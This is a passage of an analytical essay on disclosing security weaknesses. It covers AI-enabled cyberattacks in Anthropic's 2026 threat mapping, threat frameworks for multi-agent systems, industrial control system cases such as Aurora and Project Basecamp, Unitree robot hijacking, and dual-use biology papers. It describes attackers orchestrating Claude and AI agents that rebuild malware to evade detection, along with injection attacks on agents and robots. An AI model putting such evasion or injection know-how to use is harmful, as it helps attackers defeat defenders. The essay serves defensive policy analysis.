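Anthropic tried a different format in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that an attacker with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

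The results help defenders set priorities because they include both how common a technique is and how risky its users are. Neither figure contains instructions an attacker could follow. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. But those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A defender who ranked techniques by frequency would start with malware development, which mostly happens on the attacker's own computer, where the defender can't see it. Ranking by risk would shift attention to lateral movement, which happens inside the defender's network.

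Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts and published no indicators, though Anthropic continued to share indicators with partners in government and industry. They selected accounts with enough recorded detail to map, so their figures don't represent all attackers who use AI, or even all those Anthropic banned. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

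The general prose of the November report also left out some of the behaviour that defenders would most want to look for. With access to the group's accounts, Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002. Three that they name are missing from MITRE's entry, including remote logins to other machines and the packaging of stolen data. Both were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts.

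GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts had used more techniques than its 30. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude chain techniques together and decide what to do next with little human involvement. All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but ATT&CK had no category for this orchestration, so the mapping missed what made the group so dangerous. Nobody had withheld the information, since Anthropic had described the orchestration at length in November.

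Without a category for orchestration, a security team that compares attackers by their techniques would put GTG-1002 alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts. A general entry on orchestration could help defenders without giving away the software. For example, it could list activity too fast for a human operator as a warning sign. MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026. But more techniques won't fill the gap by themselves, because the categories Guru and colleagues had asked for cut across techniques and describe how an attacker combines them.

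The June format met part of Easterly's criticism. It showed which tasks attackers give to AI models, across hundreds of cases instead of one, but not how often the models failed or people had to step in. It did not address Beaumont's complaint about indicators. In September, Anthropic addressed that in its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which has public sections of indicators for several groups, including network addresses that attackers used.

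By then, some indicators had become less useful for stopping new attacks. The September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer could. A published file fingerprint for such a group's malware might be out of date within hours. But it would still help an organisation find out whether the group had broken in months earlier, because rebuilding the malware doesn't change the copies already on victims' machines.

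### How much of the threat the frameworks cover

An incident report has to describe only one campaign well, but a framework is supposed to prepare its readers for many threats. It can fail by omitting some threats or describing others too vaguely. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure these failures by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together.

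The researchers started with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative AI model to look for threats in it. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did an initial review, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 main items. Each framework then got a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the percentage of items on which it scored at least 2.

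OWASP's list for agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, compared with 52.8% for MITRE ATLAS and 48.7% for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. These figures are generous because they count indirect guidance as coverage. OWASP's list gave a direct and specific mitigation for only 28 of the 193 items (14.5%), and ATLAS for 9.8%. Indirect guidance may be enough for an engineer choosing a countermeasure, but a tester would struggle to work from it.

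The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided up the threats. Injection attacks, in which hostile instructions reach an agent, account for seven items, or less than 4% of the total. Non-determinism, an agent's tendency to respond differently to the same input, accounts for 34 and had the lowest average score of any category. A framework with excellent advice on injection and little on non-determinism would therefore score badly, even if injection were the more urgent problem for most companies. The NIST framework is at a further disadvantage because it mainly covers how an organisation should manage risk, not how to stop particular attacks.

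Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category, but their own data contradict this headline finding. OWASP's list averaged 2.16 on the 19 items about identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 11 of them scored 2 or more. The researchers also caution that their threats are plausible, not confirmed. They scored the text of the frameworks, so the results can't show whether people who follow OWASP's list defend their systems better than people who follow NIST's.

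The broader conclusion that frameworks neglect what happens between agents has some independent support. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies several such gaps in another OWASP document. For instance, the guide doesn't cover an agent that becomes confused because its context combines material from several agents with different roles. It also treats one agent's invented facts as an isolated error, although other agents may accept them and pass them on.

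### Whether general advice is enough

Some security professionals doubt that most organisations would use more detail. Reacting to Anthropic's November report, Daniel Card complained in The Stack that most organisations can't stop people from choosing bad passwords, don't require a second login check on internet-facing services, and don't patch servers they know about. Attackers can defeat such organisations with simple scripts, so fixing these problems would help them more than reading about AI-run espionage. The GTG-1002 case partly supports Card, since the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

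General guidance can also help defenders against new threats. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives organisations remediation guidance against intrusions that attackers carry out at machine speed with AI agents. Defenders can act on such advice without being able to reproduce the attack.

Defenders can test some general advice without knowing about a single attack. A company can check whether every internet-facing service requires a second login step, and an engineer can confirm that an agent has no permission to make payments. The common objection that nobody can test general advice does apply to advice that specifies only a result, such as "make the agent resistant to hostile instructions". Somebody has to send the agent hostile instructions to find out whether it resists them.

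Even a detailed test may not transfer to another system. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called AIRA in 22 attack situations covering nine categories of risk. They warn that the scores depend on AIRA's configuration. AIRA's tools could only search for information, so the researchers didn't test for tool misuse. A company whose agent can send payments would learn nothing about that danger from the results. The researchers also didn't measure how useful the agent remained, which matters to anyone adding protections because an agent that refused every request could look perfectly secure by their measure.

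A company therefore often has to design its own tests, and a description of the technique may be enough to start. The warehouse robot's owner could put up a harmless sign telling it to turn left. If the robot obeys, the owner knows the design has failed and needs no further detail. If it ignores the sign, the owner learns much less, because an attacker might still succeed with an optimised sign. Ruling that out requires either the optimised attack or enough access to the robot's design to confirm that text in the scene can't change its task. Most owners have neither and must rely on the manufacturer or an independent tester, so far fewer people need the full procedure than need the advice.

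## Industrial control systems and robots, where repairs take years

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and switches that runs physical equipment such as a power station, a waterworks or an assembly line. Programmable logic controllers do much of this work. These small, rugged computers read measurements from a machine and respond by opening a valve or starting a motor. Like most robot owners, the people who run these plants rely on the manufacturer to find and repair weaknesses, and they can wait years for a repair.

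Repairs take years partly because the equipment stays in use for decades. In 2012, US electricity companies still relied on a General Electric controller with a processor from 1987 and an operating system that reached end of life in 1999, according to *Project Basecamp* by Dale Peterson, founder of the control-system security company Digital Bond.

Repairs also take years because plants rarely shut down. Ralph Langner, who helped analyse Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, told CIO in 2011 that a day's downtime could easily cost a power plant $1 million. He didn't expect operators to pay that just to install a patch.

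The hardest problem is that many of the protocols these devices use to communicate have no authentication, so a controller obeys a correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Engineers designed the protocols to let equipment from different makers work together, usually on isolated networks. ICS-CERT (2011), the US government's emergency response team for control systems, warned that such design decisions made it impossible to patch some flaws in the near term. Adding protection to a working device could disrupt its communications and cause the plant to lose control of a process.

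### Programming errors and insecurity by design

If a controller crashes because of a programming error, the maker can issue a patch. But a device that accepts commands from anybody is working as intended. Peterson's team called this kind of equipment "insecure by design". Peterson explained that the device's documented features already include what an attacker would want to do. To fix the problem, the owner usually has to buy and install a new model that checks who is sending commands.

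Such weaknesses are very common. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) inspected 45 product families from ten major vendors, all in active use, and found at least one trivial vulnerability in each. The 53 weaknesses they reported came from insecure-by-design practices or basic failures of security design. An attacker could use them to take a device offline, change its operating settings or run unauthorised code.

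Waiting for a patch before disclosing a programming error usually delays the warning by weeks or months. If no patch is coming, the same rule could keep a weakness secret for the machine's whole life. Describing such a weakness also helps skilled attackers less than describing a programming error would, because the manual already explains how to send commands. They may still not know which commands would do physical damage, and less skilled attackers may lack a tool to send them. The dispute over the Aurora test was mostly about that knowledge of damage, and the dispute over Project Basecamp was mostly about tools.

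### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory used a controlled cyberattack to make a large diesel generator shake, smoke and destroy itself. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to find out whether an attack on a power plant's computers could wreck its machinery as well as switch it off. The public learned about the test, named Aurora, that September from CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007). CNN showed the video but agreed to a DHS request to leave out certain details, so viewers learned that such an attack was possible but not exactly how to carry it out.

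DHS had also kept the details from most of the people who would have to protect the generators. Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009) reports that the department briefed a committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's self-regulatory body, in March 2007 but forbade committee members to discuss it with NERC's other members. Power companies received a restricted advisory in June. A DHS spokesperson said that moving faster might have created a threat where none existed.

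Aurora didn't stay secret even during those months. A DHS employee described the danger and showed the video at private briefings during a trade conference in Atlanta, without his supervisors' permission. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Concerned over Threats to Electrical Grid*, the government then asked the audience not to reveal what they had heard. So some researchers and equipment makers knew about Aurora while many owners of generators did not. Warning those owners was also hard because NERC had no system for sending out such alerts. It compiled a contact list of roughly 1,800 grid owners, operators and users only after Aurora.

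Sources disagree about whether the Aurora vulnerability was fixed. The SecurityInfoWatch story described a programming flaw that had been "quietly fixed". Six years later, Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* described a gap in the grid's protection that required new hardware, and concluded that virtually no utilities had acted. Only two were installing the protective devices, and the article's four authors worked for those utilities or supported their efforts, so they had an interest in promoting the remedy. But Peterson, who considered Aurora "wildly overhyped", also thought little had been done. He told Computerworld in 2014 that either the vulnerability had never been significant or the industry had left a significant one open for seven years.

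The owners' lack of information can't fully explain this. By October 2010, NERC had sent them detailed recommendations, opened a restricted technical library and asked for progress reports every six months until they had dealt with the problem. But the recommendations were not mandatory. The Power article also argued that owners had a reason not to identify more equipment as critical, because doing so would bring it under regulation and audit.

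Cost may have been another reason. The paper estimated that a protective device cost less than a few thousand dollars, and that a small utility would need 10 to 80 of them and a very large one up to 24,000. At an assumed $3,000 each, 80 devices would cost $240,000 and 24,000 would cost $72 million, before installation. Restricted disclosure gave utilities the means to act, but nobody required them to pay for the repair.

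In May 2014, the journalist Scott Ainslie filed a freedom-of-information request with DHS for records of Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. DHS instead sent more than 800 pages about the unrelated generator project. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who co-wrote the Power article, objected in Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* (2014). He wrote that most of the pages were of little interest but that several amounted to a list of US targets and explained how to attack them. DHS replied that it had reviewed the documents to make sure their release wouldn't endanger critical infrastructure.

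Perry Pederson, who directed the DHS programme at the time of the test, thought the attack was fairly trivial for somebody with the right engineering background and access to a substation. He wrote in a blog post quoted by Threatpost, a security news site, that discovering it had taken a talented team a lot of work. But Weiss and his co-authors had explained the general mechanism in a trade magazine the year before, so if Pederson was right that discovery was the hard part, much of it was already public when DHS made its mistake. The list of targets was probably the more useful addition for an attacker.

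There is no clear evidence that the release led to an attack. In Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), Weiss attributed several later incidents to the same physical effect, including damage to motors at a US data centre and an attempt during the 2016 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid. He acknowledged that nobody could tell whether the data-centre damage was malicious, and he traced none of the incidents to the released pages. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because US officials warned in 2007 that an attack on these systems would leave few forensic traces.

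### Dillon Beresford's withdrawn talk

Dillon Beresford, a researcher at the testing company NSS Labs, planned to present flaws in Siemens controllers, along with working attack code, at a conference in Dallas in May 2011. He withdrew at the last minute after discussions with Siemens and ICS-CERT, citing the possible risk to human life. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011), DHS said it did not encourage releasing sensitive information without a tested solution.

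The delay gave Siemens time to patch some of the flaws. The company released the patch on 10 June, about three weeks after the planned talk, and ICS-CERT's *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 PLC Vulnerabilities* (2011) confirmed that it worked. Other flaws came from the design of the controllers, and a delay of a few months could do little to fix them.

Withdrawing the talk also drew attention to it. Peterson (2011) argued that the government had turned a small to moderate story into a cause célèbre. A US senator mentioned Beresford's findings at least twice, and Beresford became a star speaker at Black Hat, a much larger hacker conference. Many people there who were unfamiliar with industrial controllers would hear the technical details. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom illustrated with *Spycatcher*. Peterson wasn't sure the added attention was bad, because he thought the field needed more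 people who understood these systems.

When Beresford spoke at Black Hat that August, he described the flaws but held back 15 attack modules he had written for Metasploit, a free toolkit that both security testers and criminals use. He suggested waiting about six months so that Siemens's customers could install the patches. Langner advised him never to release the modules, calling them "dynamite". Langner expected the patches to take years to reach the plants, even if Siemens repaired everything. Peterson favoured publishing the modules to push the industry into acting, and doubted that malicious people would learn anything new from them.

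Beresford's work suggests that both were partly right. His employer spent $20,000 on Siemens equipment, and he did most of the research in his bedroom in a couple of weeks. Attackers with similar skill and money could have done the same, but a ready-made module would have saved less skilled attackers the work.

### Project Basecamp's attack tools

In January 2012, at Peterson's annual conference in Miami, six researchers led by Digital Bond presented Project Basecamp. They described weaknesses in six products from five manufacturers and released working attack code without telling the manufacturers first. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced a tool for exploiting the ageing General Electric controller and plans to add others.

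The researchers had seen what happened to Beresford. Reid Wightman, who presented the findings, said he didn't want a manufacturer to launch a publicity campaign telling customers not to worry. Peterson added that the manufacturers already knew about many of the weaknesses and had "chosen to live with" them. WIRED's *Hoping to Teach a Lesson, Researchers Release Exploits for Critical Infrastructure Software* (2012) reported that Wightman needed only 16 hours to find the most glaring problems in the General Electric device. The company had told customers in 2010 that it had no plans to add security features to older versions because of hardware and software limitations.

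Peterson had come to regard ten years of quiet warnings, including his own, as a failure, and he wanted a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep was a browser plug-in that let anybody on a café's Wi-Fi network hijack other users' accounts. Researchers had disclosed the weakness more than two years earlier, but websites had done little about it. After Firesheep came out, users complained so loudly that websites soon offered encrypted connections and made them the default a few months later. Peterson hoped that attack tools would likewise let engineers show their executives how fragile the controllers were, and that the executives would then demand and pay for secure replacements.

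Plant operators couldn't switch on a fix the way the websites had. Some of the manufacturers said they would repair certain flaws only in future generations of hardware, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Until then, the operators bore the added risk, as the hotels with master-key locks had.

Officials at the conference made that objection. Threatpost's *More from Basecamp* reports that the audience of control-system specialists received the presentation enthusiastically, but Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned the decision to publish before notifying the manufacturers. Another DHS official told WIRED that the tools would help unskilled attackers who wanted to cause trouble but had not yet worked out how. Langner supported publishing information about the weaknesses but said he would not have released the tools.

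Defenders could use the tools too. A plant engineer could run one against a spare controller and show a sceptical manager the result, which would be more persuasive than an advisory. But the engineer could do this without the tool being public. Robert M. Lee, who runs the control-system security company Dragos, has said that his firm will privately report any flaws it finds to the right people and won't publish them. He accepts that others can publish responsibly, and named Digital Bond as a firm that had done it well.

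### What followed the tools

ICS-CERT responded to Basecamp within a day or so. Its *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* warned that the tools could help less skilled attackers and advised owners to keep controllers off the internet and behind firewalls. Owners could start on these measures without waiting for a patch. They could also use public search engines to look for their own exposed devices, as an attacker would.

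In February 2012, independent researchers released more tools, which affected controllers from four manufacturers. By October, another team had used a search engine to list more than 500,000 internet-connected devices related to control systems. ICS-CERT's *Increasing Threat to Industrial Control Systems (Update A)* reported that politically motivated hackers had become more interested in these systems and were posting the addresses of exposed devices online. It warned that cheap tools had dramatically reduced the skill a novice needed, but it didn't name an attack that used the Basecamp tools. The threat had grown for several reasons at once, so the alert can't show how much Basecamp contributed.

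The supply of tools kept growing. By 2020, the security company FireEye was tracking nearly 100 tools for attacking or interacting with industrial equipment, as well as hundreds of exploit modules for general hacking toolkits, according to SecurityWeek. These figures cover the tools attackers could obtain and don't measure how often attackers succeeded with them.

The evidence that Basecamp made manufacturers act is mixed. Four years later, Peterson reported that some of the affected manufacturers had improved their development practices and added protections, such as checks that a controller's built-in software is genuine. Ten years after Basecamp, SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* concluded that the project had not led to security by design. Research by Wetzels and colleagues supports this conclusion, since they found basic weaknesses in every product family they inspected.

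Both assessments could be accurate, because a manufacturer can improve its new models while the old ones stay in service. It is hard to know how much of the improvement Basecamp caused. Stuxnet had already brought the subject to wide attention in 2010, and some manufacturers might have made the same changes anyway.

*Project Basecamp (2012)*, a post on a control-system security blog, described a debate in which end users opposed device authentication more than vendors did. Authentication can make it harder to replace a failed part or get into a machine in an emergency, so operators have practical reasons for caution. Embarrassing vendors will achieve little if their customers don't want secure products. Peterson himself blamed customers, consultants and governments as well as General Electric.

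### The PIPEDREAM warning and current US policy

In April 2022, US agencies including CISA, the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the FBI publicly warned about a set of attack tools before anyone was known to have used them destructively. Dragos called the toolset PIPEDREAM. Its developers designed it to find, disrupt and take over controllers made by Schneider Electric and Omron, along with servers that many other manufacturers' equipment uses to exchange data.

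The agencies named the affected products, described what the tools could do and recommended defences, but they didn't publish the tools. The warning covered attack techniques and the conditions under which they applied, which is more detail than a general framework gives but much less than Basecamp released.

The case for publishing was stronger for PIPEDREAM than for Aurora or Basecamp. A capable group already had the tools and could learn little from a description of them. The warning might have alerted the group that investigators had found the toolset, but owners could immediately restrict access to the named devices and watch for unusual commands. Waiting for a complete set of patches would have made little sense, because much of PIPEDREAM relied on functions that the equipment was meant to have. No destructive attack had occurred when the warning came out, but we can't tell whether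 the warning prevented one.

The US government has also become more willing to publish flaws before they are repaired. In 2012, DHS said it supported disclosure after it had given its industry partners workable solutions. CISA, which took over ICS-CERT's work, still tries to coordinate publication with the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after its first attempt to make contact, even without a patch. It can change the schedule if the threat is especially serious or the flaw affects critical infrastructure, and it considers how long customers will need to test and install an update.

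Replacing a controller in a power plant takes far longer than 45 days, so under CISA's policy some owners will learn of a flaw when the public does, before they can remove it. The policy is still useful, partly because it puts pressure on manufacturers and partly because owners can take temporary measures, such as moving a controller behind a firewall. The timetable applies only to what CISA publishes, so an independent researcher can still do what Peterson's team did.

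### Disclosures about Unitree robots

Similar disputes are beginning to arise over robots. Most of the best-known cases involve Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoid and four-legged robots. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a threat report from the security company Recorded Future, summarises several of them.

In 2025, researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, a robot dog made by Unitree. Outsiders could use it to locate robots around the world and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner hadn't changed the default login details, they could also take full control. Unitree disputed that this was a deliberate backdoor, but it shut down the service, which closed the main route into many robots at once from its own side. General Electric could not have done the same for a controller inside a substation.

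A second disclosure that year described a flaw in the wireless set-up process of several newer Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within radio range could take complete control of a robot, and the compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. They published their findings with working code in September. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

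Both sides of the Basecamp dispute could find support in this case. Unitree released no public repair during months of private contact, then announced fixes within about ten days of publication. But it announced them before all customers had received them, and anyone could download the published code in the meantime. The timing suggests that publication sped up the repair but doesn't prove it, because Unitree may already have been working on it.

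Other researchers reported that the G1 was sending data about itself and its surroundings to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The data may have included sound, video and a map of the room. Recorded Future published the address of a server that received the data, which owners can search for and block.

At a hacker event in Shanghai, researchers showed that they could hijack a Unitree humanoid by voice or over a short-range wireless link, then spread the attack to nearby robots, including ones not in active use. Recorded Future describes the result and the channels but not the working method. From that description, an owner can tell that switching a robot to standby doesn't make it safe, and can decide to keep it away from areas where strangers can get close.

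### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of most connected products sold in the European Union, including robots, to report any flaw in their products that they learn somebody is exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. They must also report severe security incidents, for which the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

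These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The reporting duty covers products sold before the act's main requirements take effect in December 2027, so it applies to many older controllers as well as new robots.

However, the duty doesn't apply to a flaw that researchers have found but nobody has exploited. If the act had applied in May 2025, the private report about Unitree's wireless set-up would not by itself have triggered the 24-hour deadline. Researchers whose messages go unanswered will still have to decide whether to publish.

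The act's main requirements address this more directly. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and deal with flaws throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. Five years may be reasonable for a robot that its owner soon replaces, but it would have covered only a small part of the General Electric controller's life.

### Where robots differ from control systems

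Robots and industrial controllers both turn commands into movement, so a hasty repair to either can be dangerous. ICS-CERT worried that changes to a controller would disrupt its communications. Liu and colleagues point out that protections running on a robot must finish within strict time limits. A security check that delays a stop command could cause a collision. Manufacturers therefore need time to test a repair on real machines, even when the software is quick to write.

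Commercial pressure may also lead robot makers to repeat the mistakes that made old controllers insecure. Recorded Future expects manufacturers to neglect security as they compete to cut costs and gain customers. Some flaws in Unitree's robots already stem from decisions about whom the robot should trust. If companies build large fleets around such decisions, correcting those decisions will become more expensive every year.

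Robots differ from industrial control systems mainly in that manufacturers can often update them remotely. One repair could reach thousands of robots in days, while repairing a control system can mean shutting down a power station. A short delay before publication therefore gives the manufacturer time to fix most of the robots before attackers read about the flaw. The delay should have an end date, because the manufacturer could otherwise stop responding, as Unitree appears to have done.

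But the connection that delivers updates can be dangerous. The Go1's weakness was in a remote service, and an attacker who takes complete control of a robot may be able to block later repairs. Owners may also cut the connection. Recorded Future advises companies to separate robots from the rest of their network and watch for data going abroad. A company that responds by blocking all traffic to the manufacturer will keep its floor plans private, but its robots will stop receiving updates.

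Remote updates can't fix a hardware flaw or help a robot that its manufacturer no longer supports. They may only partly prevent people from tricking the AI models that direct some robots, since those attacks exploit how the models interpret language. A two-year-old robot with one of these weaknesses could be about as hard to fix as a twenty-year-old controller.

Attackers can also get access to a robot more easily than to a working substation, because they can buy one and practise on it. Robots move among the public, so an attacker may be able to get within radio range by walking past. On the other hand, a warehouse can usually stop a suspect robot and have people carry the boxes for a day, which is much less disruptive than shutting down a power plant. The warehouse will lose that option if it no longer employs enough people to do the work.

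## Dangerous biology, where a publication may have no remedy

Dual-use research produces knowledge that people can use for good or ill. US policy has long singled out a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which is life sciences research that someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Research on a dangerous virus is the standard example, because the same findings may be useful to both a vaccine developer and someone planning a deliberate outbreak. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that seemingly harmless discoveries can also be dual-use. They think nobody can draw a clear line between biological information that is safe to share and information that should stay secret.

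When a biological weakness becomes public, there is often no equivalent of a software patch, because a vaccine or drug may take years to develop or may never work. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the original target without further effort by the attacker. A well-meaning laboratory can also cause harm by accident when it repeats a published experiment.

### A model of an attack on the milk supply

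The biological case most like an AI risk framework was a modelling study that involved no laboratory work. In 2005, Lawrence Wein, a Stanford professor of management science, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the US milk supply. They estimated that one attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people. Like a risk framework, their study described a system's weaknesses and recommended protections, including locks, testing and better processing. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), removing the threat would cost an extra cent per half-gallon of milk.

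The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 30 May, but the US health department asked the journal to withdraw it. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the paper a "road map for terrorists". He thought it gave too much detail about where the milk supply was vulnerable, according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The objection surprised Wein. He had discussed the work with the department, the White House and the dairy industry the previous autumn, and had sent a copy to a health official who never replied.

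*Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal held the paper back for about a month while the Academy met officials, then published it without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained in an editorial that he could find nothing in the paper that would matter to a terrorist and wasn't already available on the web. He added that many food-protection guidelines were voluntary, so alerting the public and state governments could lead more companies to follow them. The health department was not persuaded, and its spokesman said the department would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

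Alberts's point about the web doesn't fully answer Simonson, because Wein and Liu's model compared the effects of different attacks, which the scattered facts online did not. But FAS (2005), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that some scientists who had reviewed the paper thought its assumptions were alarmist and wanted it rebutted rather than censored. Keeping the paper secret would have made a public rebuttal hard to write and even harder to check.

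There is little evidence that the paper improved safeguards. The Academy learned in talks with officials that milk processors had made improvements after the attacks of September 2001, but these came before the paper. They meant that the danger was probably lower than Wein and Liu had estimated, and Wein accepted that their figures might need lowering. When the paper came out, he complained that neither the food industry nor the government had perceptibly moved from thinking about food safety to thinking about deliberate attacks.

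The main legal change took another eleven years. *And Then There Were Seven* (van Laack, 2016) reports that the US had no specific requirements to protect food against deliberate contamination until Congress ordered them in a food-safety law. The Food and Drug Administration published the resulting rule in May 2016. Wein and Liu may have contributed to the climate in which Congress acted, but none of these accounts connects the rule to their paper. *Lawrence Wein* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014), a look back at his career, links his work on other threats to changes in government policy, but on milk it mentions only the improvements made after 2001.

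Simonson's fear hasn't come true either, as far as anyone has reported. The lack of an attack is weak evidence that publication was safe, because attacks of this kind were already extremely rare. Even if the paper had doubled a very small risk, twenty years without an attack would still be the most likely outcome.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

A contagious virus can keep spreading, unlike contaminated milk, which stops doing harm once shops withdraw it. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion using a different method. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. Lewis and colleagues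 cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Both manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011, the board recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Paul Keim's *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board had consulted experts in influenza and public health and concluded that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. The board was worried about accidents as well as attacks. *US biosecurity board revises stance on mutant-flu studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports its fear that more laboratories would take up this research once they had the details, making an accidental escape of a virus more likely.

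Redaction would have hindered defenders too. People who monitor bird flu could have used the details to judge which natural strains were becoming more dangerous. A bare statement that the virus could become contagious would not have helped them. Lewis and colleagues describe the dilemma by treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the details could help somebody who wanted to cause an outbreak, but withholding them could make the natural virus harder to monitor.

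As a compromise, the missing details could have gone only to people who needed them, but somebody would have had to decide which laboratories and health agencies in dozens of countries qualified, and then rely on every recipient to keep the details secret. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference before the board saw the papers, so part of the information was already public.

Governments had no good legal tool for restricting publication. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls, which normally govern shipments of weapons and sensitive equipment. The main alternative was to classify the research as a state secret. Lewis and colleagues note that critics have called both methods inappropriate for biology. Even a well-designed national system would have struggled because the problem was international. The National Academies' *Official Statements*, a list of documents from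 the dispute, includes a December 2011 WHO warning that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for pandemics. That agreement depends on countries sharing their flu viruses, and a country that had shared its samples could reasonably object if American or Dutch officials denied it the results.

The WHO advised full publication in February 2012, and the NSABB reversed its position at the end of March. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once it had gone through further scientific review and revision. Both papers came out later that year.

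According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board changed its mind after considering new and clarified information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease behaved, further advice from flu experts, and security information. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board had come to better understand what the work meant for public health, since viruses already circulating in birds were closer to spreading among mammals than they might seem. His explanation made the threat look more serious, but it also strengthened the case for publication, because defenders need to watch for a danger that may arise naturally.

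A third of the board still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on both sides largely unresolved. The board members did agree that the process had been poor. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board said better ways to communicate dual-use research were urgently needed. By the time anyone asked how much to publish, the experiments were finished, several groups knew the results, and the publicity had begun.

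### When secrecy delays the remedy

Keeping a biological danger secret until a treatment exists can go wrong, as a case from 2013 shows. Researchers reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available.

But other teams needed the sequence, or samples, to develop an antitoxin, so the decision reduced the number of people who could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked and that the toxin was less novel than it had seemed. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger used to justify it was largely a mistake.

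Lewis and colleagues, who recount this case, suggest several ways of judging what to publish. An author should first ask how much the information adds to what is already widely available. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the author should ask which is the hardest to obtain, because publishing that one helps an attacker most. It may be a general method with many uses, or the practical skill that scientists acquire at the bench and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. An author should also consider what attackers lack, since information is especially hazardous when it lets them do without money, equipment or staff. Because techniques get cheaper, an author has to consider how useful the information will be in later years as well as at publication.

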